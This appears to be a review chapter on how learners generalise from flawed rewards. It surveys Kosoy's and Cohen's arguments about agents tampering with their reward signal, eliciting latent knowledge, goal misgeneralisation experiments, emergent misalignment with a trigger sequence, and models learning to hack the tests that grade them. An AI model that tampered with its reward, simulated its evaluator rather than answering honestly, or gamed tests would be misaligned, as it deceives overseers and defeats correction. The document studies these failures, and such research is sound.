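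Language models may learn normative assumptions from their training text. People constantly say what others want and where they went wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from how often people agree that they must share such assumptions. A network that predicts human writing has to predict these judgements too, so it could learn the assumptions as facts about how people talk. "What the owner wants" might then have a short description after all, something like "what a sensible, well-informed person would say the owner wants". However, that description relies on human judgement and is very close to a different one, "what people will actually say".

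### When approval fits as well as the truth

A learner with a good model of people can describe "what the owner will approve" about as easily as "what the owner wants". Approval may even be easier to describe, because it is an observable event. Both rules fit the bare rooms, where the owner approves exactly when the floor is clean, and so does the rule that refers only to the signal. The table adds the approval rule and the signal rule to the earlier example, again with invented lengths.

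| Rule for the reward | Length from nothing | Length given M | Probability given M |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants | 200 bits | 15 bits | 9% |
| No dirt in the picture | 20 bits | 18 bits | 1% |
| What the owner will approve | 190 bits | 14 bits | 18% |
| Whatever number arrives | 14 bits | 12 bits | 72% |

With only the first two rules, the intended reward would have a probability of 89%. Adding the other two lowers this to 9%, although the intended reward is still 8 times as likely as the clean picture. Slightly different lengths would make a different rule the most likely, so the table is not a forecast. It shows that a model of people can make the intended reward more likely than the proxy in Kosoy's argument and still leave the intended reward unlikely overall.

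Labels are also less useful for rejecting the rule about approval than the rule about the clean picture. If the owner lifts the rug, finds dust and sends a 0, that label is evidence against the rule about the picture but not the rule about approval, because the owner did not approve. Careful inspection brings approval closer to what the owner wants, but the two still differ wherever the robot can do something the owner would fail to notice.

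Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the same problem in 2021 for systems that answer questions, and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The task is to train a system to report what it knows, including things that people cannot check. Suppose the robot also answers the question "Is the floor clean?", and the owner trains it only in rooms where a thorough check is possible, so that every label is correct. The robot could learn to report the state of the floor or to predict what the owner would conclude, and either rule gets every training question right. If there is dust under a rug that the owner never lifts, a robot that reports the state of the floor answers "no", while one that predicts the owner's conclusion answers "yes".

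In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) put this in mathematical form using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show how the variables in an environment, the agent's decisions and its training reward affect one another. A variable is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent's own model rates as most probable. A football referee who believes a good linesman's rare mistake, and rules accordingly, is honest but not truthful. They prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a reasonable way to train an honest agent.

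The trouble comes from what they call goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of conditions available for training, U the training reward and Ũ some other reward. The environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

the best policies under U = the best policies under Ũ, in every condition in S

This is weaker than Kosoy's first premise, because the two rewards may differ in value as long as the same behaviour is best for both. Friedl and colleagues call Ũ substantially divergent if, in some condition, every policy that is best under Ũ does very badly under U.

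Their basic lemma has a short proof. Suppose an agent is optimal for Ũ in all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U throughout S, so a training method that accepts any agent optimal for U on S might produce it. In a condition outside S where the rewards diverge, the agent pursues Ũ and does very badly by U.

They then apply the lemma to an evaluator who marks answers. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an "evaluation simulator", an agent that gives the answer the evaluator would believe. In their example, an engineer correctly labels code as sound or faulty, and the system later has to judge code with errors too subtle for the engineer to spot. A second theorem shows that if an agent can predict some of the evaluator's training mistakes from what it observes, it must repeat them to earn the highest possible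 reward, which makes it dishonest. Purely random mistakes need not have this effect.

The theorem about a perfect evaluator is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to training methods that are indifferent between capable agents, and Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent if, as far as the developers know, it might produce either agent. A method with a known bias towards honesty would fall outside the theorem. The theorem therefore shows that developers who do not know the inductive bias cannot be certain which agent they will get, but not that the simulator is more likely than the honest agent. The lemma can even support the cancellation hope. If U is the proxy and Ũ is an intended reward that diverges substantially from it, the lemma implies that training on the proxy may produce an agent with the intended goal.

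Whether a simplicity bias favours honesty depends on whether answering honestly is simpler than simulating the evaluator. An honest agent has to translate its own concepts into the words of the question, while a simulator has to work out what the evaluator would believe. If the agent's concepts match human ones, as Wentworth hopes, the translation is short. If the agent has a much more detailed or unfamiliar picture of the world, the translation could be long, while the evaluator's beliefs would be no harder to describe. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the agent and its developers share the same variables.

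Trying to avoid all labelling errors can also introduce a new rival. Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, points out that people who want flawless labels must limit themselves to situations they understand well. A system trained to recognise true statements could then learn that "true" means obvious and familiar. He also considers a system that counts a statement as true if somebody presses the keys that label it true. That rule fits any set of labels, even one with mistakes.

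### The hypothesis that the reward is the number received

The corresponding rule for an agent's goal is that reward is the number the agent receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, studied an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. Its designers send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

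The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent chooses its actions to make the number as high as possible. The box removes the problem of misspecification, because its number is always right. The agent's past rewards still fit both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then equal the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box.

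The evidence can only favor the hypothesis that the reward is whatever number arrives over the hypothesis that it depends on the floor. If the owner catches the cleaning robot tampering with the computer and sends it a 0, the first hypothesis predicts that 0. If the tampering succeeds, the robot receives a 1, and the second hypothesis is wrong. Every label reaches the robot as a number, so no labels could overturn the case for the first hypothesis the way the 43 labels could overturn the case for a clean picture.

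In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says designers can't just tell the agent what the number stands for, because nobody knows how to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that selects actions accordingly. Language models accept instructions in words, but training determines how they act on them, so the question of how that training generalises comes up again.

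Cohen and colleagues' argument assumes that an advanced agent is, in the words of Cohen's essay, "not likely to have a large inductive bias against" the hypothesis about the physical reward. This assumption is weaker than Kosoy's premises, under which the bias favours the rival. An agent that considers the rival improbable may still find it worth testing.

Suppose the agent can keep the box at 0.6 by working, and has 1,000 steps left. Holding up a paper with a 1 on it takes one step. If the box hypothesis is right, the agent loses at most 0.6. If the camera hypothesis is right, it gains 0.4 on each of the 1,000 steps, 400 in all. The test is worthwhile unless the odds against the camera hypothesis are above 400/0.6, or about 667 to 1, which takes a bias of about 9.4 bits. Deterring the agent would take about 2.7 bits with ten steps left, and about 19.3 bits with a million. The designers would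 need a stronger bias the further ahead the agent plans.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar effect in a program that serves a person whose preferences it is uncertain about. The program might assign a small probability to the hypothesis that a manipulated person truly wants whatever the manipulation makes them pursue. Since the program can choose the manipulation, it can make the person pursue something that is very easy to provide, and the gain if the hypothesis is true may outweigh its low probability.

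The most direct objection to the assumption is that some agents have a large bias against the physical hypothesis. Cohen accepts this for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because "the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning" is far shorter than the physical hypothesis, which has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and the memory cell that records who won. But he expects most economically useful agents to model the real world, often by building on pretrained models. Such agents would already have concepts of computers and memory cells, so the physical hypothesis would need little extra description.

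This also qualifies Kosoy's fourth premise. A rule about certain input bits is short even for a learner that knows nothing, but such a learner doesn't know that a computer produces the bits, so it can't plan to seize that computer. It can act on the rule dangerously only once it has a rich model of the world. A model that rich is likely to include people, which would also shorten the description of what they want.

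In estimates he deliberately biased towards optimism, Cohen gives a 25% chance that the assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents built without precautions against this problem, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90% of them. His main support is an analogy with dogmatism: an agent that dismissed a reasonable hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many others, which would make it less competent. The analogy is not conclusive, since training could bias an agent against this one hypothesis and leave the rest of its reasoning intact.

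Turner and others reject an earlier step in the argument because they doubt that training produces agents that seek reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent that must master unfamiliar video games from their scores, with only 50 attempts at each, cannot do well without working out where the score comes from.

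## Experiments with agents whose training fits two goals

Cohen's reply concerns an agent that has to work out where a video game's score comes from. Researchers have run experiments with much simpler games, in which two goals earn the same score throughout training. They then put the agent in new levels where the two goals require different actions, and its behaviour shows which goal it learned. These experiments test Kosoy's second premise, because the training rewards favour neither goal. They also give some evidence about her third, although the goal the agent learns may be simpler in one sense (shorter to state, easier to see or learned earlier) and not in another.

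### A coin at the end of every level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play it from screen pixels. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising routes.

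In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was the same across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to go to the wall or to move right. The agent went through the wall and kept going in all 114 trials. The agent also has a critic, a part that predicts future reward and is used in training to adjust the part that acts. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the wall, and a coin in the picture made no significant difference to its predictions. The two parts of the agent had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

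Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20% of levels, so that some levels distinguished the two goals. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, the agents ran past it much less often, and higher percentages reduced this further. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a modest number of distinguishing labels overturned a strong bias.

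Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it got most of its coins by bumping into them. They also trained agents with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Those agents found coins throughout the test levels, including in the first four fifths, where no coin had appeared in training. Training on one kind of situation that distinguished the two goals was enough to eliminate the rival goal in places the training data did not cover. The patched proxy showed that the cleaning robot's owner could not rely on this.

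### Cheese near one corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in random mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignored cheese elsewhere in the test mazes. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and gradually increased the region's size from 1 (a single square) to 16. The mouse's reward in the test mazes rose as the region grew, but the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

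This result surprised the researchers because the cheese could appear anywhere in a region of more than one square during training, so a mouse that simply went to the corner would often miss it. Training should therefore have discouraged going to the corner. Critics of the tie-breaking view cite the result as a case of inductive bias outweighing reward.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the agent trained with cheese in a five-by-five region. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. Even after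 they controlled for the number of steps, the agent was more likely to go to cheese that was closer to the split in a straight line in the picture. They found mostly similar patterns in more than a dozen other agents trained with the cheese in different regions.

Another result weakens the case that bias outweighed reward. A co-author, posting on a forum as monte m, reported that the agent always found the cheese when the cheese was inside the five-by-five region. An agent that simply went to the corner would lose reward in training, but one that headed for the corner and went to the cheese when it was near would lose none. That behavior earns as much training reward as always going to the cheese, so the bias may only have decided between equally rewarded goals.

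The mixed rule takes longer to state than "go to the cheese", so training did not pick the goal with the shortest description. The mixed rule may still have been easier to learn, because the mouse can follow a fixed direction for most of the journey and has to notice cheese only at close range. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the forum version of the work, describes the agent's goals as richer than even this combination of cheese and corner.

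The network did represent the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one stage of the network, whose activity tracked it. When they replaced this activity with a recording from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's most likely move where the paths split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. A recording from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. They could often send the mouse to a chosen spot by raising one of the 32,768 activation values at that stage. Like the language models that encoded grammar but did not rely on it, the network had information about the cheese that it did not always use. Another forum post, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, suggests that the cause may be particular channels that work unreliably in mazes unlike the training ones. In that case, the mouse may sometimes go to the corner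 because the network fails to detect the cheese.

### Simple policies first

A newer experiment, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), followed an agent through its training. The cheese was in the top left corner of a grid in about a third of episodes and placed uniformly at random in the rest, so in most episodes it was not in the corner. Early in training, the agent still moved up and left at random. Later, it headed straight for the corner region, passing through the cheese if it could do so on the way. It went directly to the cheese only in the last phase.

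At each phase change, the agent's regret (its average shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped sharply and its complexity rose. Elliott and colleagues measured complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, which is low when a large volume of nearby parameter settings performs almost as well. By this measure, going to the corner is simpler than going to the cheese, although the two goals take about equally long to state.

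They had predicted this order from a theory of an idealised learner that follows a version of Bayes' rule. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner favours whichever policy has the lower value of

n × regret + λ × log n

where n is the number of episodes so far. This has the same form as the trade-off between reward and complexity that Hubinger described, with a weight on complexity of (log n)/n, which shrinks as training continues. Suppose the corner policy loses 0.01 points per episode compared with the cheese policy, and its λ is lower by 5 (both numbers are invented). The cheese policy then overtakes it after about 4,200 episodes. With a loss of only 0.001 points, that takes about 54,500 episodes. A bias can therefore outweigh reward for a while, and designers who stop training too early may get an agent whose goal the data already count against.

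If the two policies earn exactly the same reward in training, as in Kosoy's first premise, the learner continues to favour the simpler one however long training lasts. This preference grows with more data, because the difference in λ is multiplied by log n. The earlier calculation for the cleaning robot kept the odds fixed because it treated each reward as a single hypothesis that fits the data exactly. In a network, many parameter settings fit only approximately, and more data excludes them faster around the complex policy. On this theory, a million more bare rooms would strengthen the robot's bias towards the simpler policy. This remains a prediction, because real training only resembles the idealised learner.

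### Colour, shape and luck

In the coin and cheese experiments, the agent could have learned to pursue either an object or a location. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained a mouse to reach a randomly placed yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

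Agents may follow colour rather than shape because colour is simpler, since the network receives colours directly but has to learn to recognise shapes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze. They noticed that the original game shrank its pictures before passing them to the network, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

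The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find a yellow line with either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents relying on the green grid tended to go for the green line, while those relying on the red grid went for the gem. The apparent preference for shape was therefore mostly a preference for one grid. Their evidence was a correlation across agents that explained 56% of the variation, less than they had expected, so something else probably contributed.

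Nothing in the task made one grid better than the other, and the agents differed only in their random seed. This supports Kosoy's remark that luck may decide the outcome when inductive bias doesn't. Exceptions were rare. Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied colour and shape on a larger scale. They first trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more. Each agent chose between the objects in 276 pairs, including some with a colour or shape it had never seen. Shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found. So neither feature is simpler for networks in general,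 and which one matters more depends on details of the pictures and the network.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents in this part of the study never had to choose between two objects during training.

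An agent's first goal also affected what it learned from its second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of each of the goal's features, at a rate that depends on the feature, until their values add up to a fixed total. Suppose that total is 5 and shape gains value four times as fast as colour. After training on a red cross, being a cross is worth 4 and being red is worth 1. If the next goal is a black cross, the agent already values it at 4, so training adds only 1 more point, 0.8 to the cross shape and 0.2 to black. Black would have gained a full point if the second goal had also had a new shape. Red keeps its value of 1, although it no longer earns any reward.

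By this account, a feature that already predicts reward can keep a learner from learning another that predicts it equally well. The model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, including one based only on the last stage of training. However, a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, which matters given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

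### Following a partner and felling trees

Shah and colleagues give an example that nobody designed to show misgeneralisation. An agent moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it is sometimes joined by an expert program that visits the spheres in the correct order and drops out at a random point. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert had gone.

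For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. "Follow your partner" is shorter to state and easier to carry out than "find the correct order, by trial and error if necessary". The designers had also trained the agent to predict its partner's position, which may have made the partner unusually easy to attend to.

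This case is relevant to Kosoy's fourth premise because the agent received its past reward as one of its inputs. The rule "do whatever makes this number go up" fitted the training data and is very close to her rule about certain bits in the input. An agent that followed it would have abandoned the anti-expert after the first few penalties. A short description was therefore not enough to make the agent learn a rule about the reward signal. But this agent gave little sign of planning ahead, and the argument about seizing the signal concerns agents that do.

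In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent's own success created the distinguishing situation. It lived on a grid of 100 squares with up to ten trees and earned 1 point for every tree it chopped down. If n trees were standing, and n was less than ten, the chance of a new one at each step was

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11, but never less than one in a million

This comes to about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one. With none, a new tree takes a million steps on average to appear. The best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. While the agent was unskilled, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward. So it learned to chop whatever it could reach, and in most copies of the environment it cut down every tree. It then got almost no reward for a long period before it learned to chop only when at least seven trees were standing.

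The agent learned to chop as fast as possible before it learned the sustainable policy, which takes longer to state. Later rewards corrected this, but only after the agent had cut too many trees. In runs where no tree could grow back once all were gone, it never recovered. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralisation. One could also call it ignorance, since an agent that has never seen a bare grid cannot know that trees would stop growing there.

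### A rule for predicting the winner

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, proposes that training produces whichever successful goal needs the fewest parameters to encode. In a network with three parameters, the settings that produce a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one parameter and a line if it fixes two. A training run that starts at a random point is more likely to end up on the surface. The post reports no experiments, but Elliott and colleagues' experiment supports the idea, because the local learning coefficient measures something similar to this parameter count.

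One of the post's examples is Monster Gridworld, another game from Shah and colleagues. An agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. A shield is used up when it destroys a monster, so shields are useful only while monsters remain. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, these agents kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

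According to the post, the agents had learned something like "collect shields and apples", which is simpler than "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples". That fits the direction of the error. But the agents collected fewer shields than they would have if they had always preferred shields to apples, so their behaviour lay between the two goals, which a rule that picks one goal from a list cannot predict.

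For CoinRun, the post compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". It leaves out "go to the coin", which also earns full reward in training and is at least as short as the first. Going to the end may still need fewer parameters, since the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin, but nobody has counted them.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games is harder for the rule to explain. The agent earns reward by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues think the agent learned to collect as many keys as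 possible and sometimes visit a chest, a goal that takes longer to state than the rewarded one, "open chests". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of this game to test a training method.

| Task | Intended goal | Behaviour in the test | Shorter to state than the intended goal? | Why it may have been easier to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Kept moving right | About equal | No need to recognise a coin |
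| Maze, cheese always in the corner | Reach the cheese | Went to the corner | About equal | Same place every time |
| Maze, cheese in a five-by-five region | Reach the cheese | Headed for the corner unless the cheese was near | Longer | Cheese matters only at close range |
| Yellow line | Reach the line | Mostly went by colour | About equal | The network receives colours directly |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collected every key first | Longer | The agent reaches keys more often than it opens chests |
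| Expert partner | Visit the spheres in order | Followed a misleading partner | Shorter | Extra training on the partner's position |
| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collected more shields than it needed | Shorter | Monsters were nearly always present |
| Trees | Chop sustainably | Felled every tree at first | Shorter | Early on, faster chopping always paid |

The winning goal was clearly shorter to state in only three of the eight cases. Ease of learning explains more of them, but that kind of explanation is easy to find once the result is known. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure which goal is easier to learn before they see which one wins. Elliott and colleagues came closest by deriving the order of the phases from a theory and measuring complexity separately from behaviour.

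A reader of the forum post suggested looking at the order in which an agent learns rather than the complexity of its final goal. The trees and the agent that went to the corner first both fit this suggestion, with the simpler policy coming first each time. The distinction matters when training is short, or when an early policy already earns full reward and the agent has no reason to change.

### Correct rewards and simple goals

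In all of these experiments, the designers rewarded the goal they intended. In CoinRun, for example, the agent earned points for the coin and was meant to pursue it. The results therefore show how a learner's bias selects among goals that fit the training data, but not whether that bias can correct for a mistaken reward. If the designers had instead wanted the agent to reach the end of the level and had rewarded the coin as a proxy, the same training would have produced an agent that did what they wanted. CoinRun would then be a small example of the cancellation that Byrnes had in mind.

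The swap works because the end of the level is at least as easy to learn as the coin. But none of these games has an intended goal as complicated as the human preferences in Kosoy's fourth premise. If learners tend to pick up the easier goal even when the two are about equally short to describe, they should favour it more strongly when the intended goal is much longer, at least if they start with no knowledge of people.

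All of the agents here started untrained. Mini and colleagues' networks had 3.5 million parameters and Brown and Young's had 4.8 million, a tiny fraction of the number in a current language model, and they learned only from their mazes. A network that already had concepts of coins, keys and what players usually want might generalise differently.

The experiments also do not show how often misgeneralisation happens. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. They suggest testing agents by varying, one at a time, features that never change during training, such as the coin's position, and counting how many of these changes reveal an unintended goal.

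## How language models generalise from flawed rewards

Pretrained language models start with much of the knowledge that the maze agents lacked. Several research groups have fine-tuned such models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) on data with a known flaw. Because the researchers know what the correct training signal would have been, these experiments can show whether a learner's bias makes up for a mistaken signal, which the maze experiments could not.

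### Students that outdo their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from the worry that people will one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. To study this in advance, the OpenAI team let a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the system under supervision. They trained the small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained a second copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their measure of success is

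performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is a model's accuracy against the correct labels. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%. The student has then recovered half of the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers none of it.

| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
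|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Choose between two answers about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

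On the language benchmarks, the hoped-for cancellation partly occurred. Students trained only on flawed labels still got many questions right that their supervisors had got wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already represents many tasks well, so the labels only have to elicit what it has learned. Wentworth hoped the same would be true of human values. Burns and colleagues' explanation fits particularly well with the finding that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

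Reward modelling gave the poorest result, with the students barely improving on their supervisors at predicting people's preferences between chatbot answers. This task matters most for Kosoy's argument because those preferences are the closest thing in these experiments to an intended reward.

Longer training could also reduce the student's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training examples once. With unlimited examples, a student that fits the labels would copy its supervisor exactly, just as enough rewarded crumbs would overcome a cleaning robot's bias towards a clean floor. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and 15 on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

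Burns and colleagues had more success with an extra training term that favours confident predictions, even when these contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, so it can help only where that answer is better than the supervisor's. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but made no difference to reward modelling.

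*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later gave a mathematical account that traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and warns against training the student for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its supervisor on tasks with numerical answers by at least as much as the two disagree. To improve on its supervisor's labels, a student has to depart from them, which ordinary training discourages.

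Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their version. First, a future system will probably have a detailed model of its human supervisors, so "what the supervisor would say" will be an easy rule for it to learn. Their students may have had no comparable model of the mistakes a small language model makes. Second, the pretraining text contained people's own good answers to similar tasks, so the students had already been trained on examples of the skill that the labels were meant to elicit. Pretraining text may contain no such examples for tasks that no human can do.

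### Narrow training with broad effects

The supervisors' mistakes were mixed in with correct labels. Generalisation can look very different when the training examples consistently show bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues came across this by accident, as *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts, when they fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models went on to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. For example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, mention an increased tendency to promote anti-human views. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. Experts who took part in a survey before the result came out had not expected it, according to Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. (Edward Turner is not the Alex Turner who criticised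 Bostrom.)

Examples that contain only insecure code fit at least two rules: write insecure code and otherwise carry on as before, or act as a malicious assistant would. The rules agree on all the training data but differ on almost everything else, so this is an instance of Kosoy's second premise in a pretrained model. The models moved some way towards the second, broader rule, but they misbehaved much more on some test questions than on others.

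The broad rule may well be the simpler one for such a model. Its pretraining text is full of malicious characters, so it has already learned the concept, while the narrow rule needs an extra clause limiting the malice to code. Several findings suggest that the broad rule is easier to learn. A 2026 analysis by Soligo and colleagues, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Tan and colleagues suggest that the broad solution may be more "stable". Small changes to the parameters of a stable solution worsen its fit only slightly, as with the policies that have a low local learning coefficient in Elliott and colleagues' mazes.

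In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task, looking for parameter settings that fitted the examples equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong example. They could also use a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would later behave on particular questions, which suggests that the pattern of misbehaviour depends partly on what the model had learned earlier.

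These results measure an inductive bias more directly than the maze experiments do, because they compare two solutions to the same training data in one network. They also show that a bias towards familiar concepts, which Wentworth counted on, can lead away from the intended goal. The bias spreads a mistake in the training data beyond coding, although the model's owner might have hoped it would stay there.

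The examples need not be harmful. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. The same kind of training on popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers propose that the model treats the odd answers as a sign of bad intent and shifts away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. If so, the rule it learns would not be one a programmer would call short, since nothing about recorder solos implies malice.

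Distinguishing examples can limit how far misbehaviour spreads. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code, with a special sequence of characters only in the requests that led to insecure code. The model behaved well when the sequence was absent, but when it was present, the model gave misaligned answers even on subjects well beyond code.

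### Learning to game the tests

Designers are more likely to reward bad behaviour by accident than to train a model to write insecure code on purpose. For instance, they might give full reward to a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Tan and colleagues confirmed that training on examples of such reward hacking can also cause emergent misalignment.

Models need few examples to learn reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can either solve a mathematical problem or tamper with the program that checks the answer. Passing the check is the proxy reward and a correct answer is the intended one, so the researchers can measure exactly how often the two differ. When they trained models on another model's outputs, the trained models learned to hack even when as little as 1% of the data consisted of hacking examples.

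The effect also appears in the kind of training that AI companies use for their products. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied production reinforcement learning at Anthropic and found that rewarding a model for behaviour its designers did not intend can lead to emergent misalignment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite the study as evidence that models come to treat a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their output, as a separate target from doing the task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same progression, in which repeated training can turn a shortcut that exploits one weak test into a general way of pursuing whatever an evaluator can be made to reward.

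Correct rewards do not always prevent reward hacking, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with an instruction that encouraged it to hack the tests. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, chose ones that did not hack, and filtered out any remaining hacks, which left 146 honest solutions with the reasoning that led to them. They fine-tuned a model on these solutions without the encouraging instruction, and it hacked more often than before. According to Azarbal's summary, this can happen even when the test problems come from the same source as the training problems.

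The model seems to have learned the habit of hacking from the reasoning in its training examples. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Every final answer was honest, but training also made the reasoning before it more likely. By Bayes' rule, that reasoning was evidence for a disposition to hack, even though the final answers were not, because a model inclined to hack is more likely to dwell on the tests.

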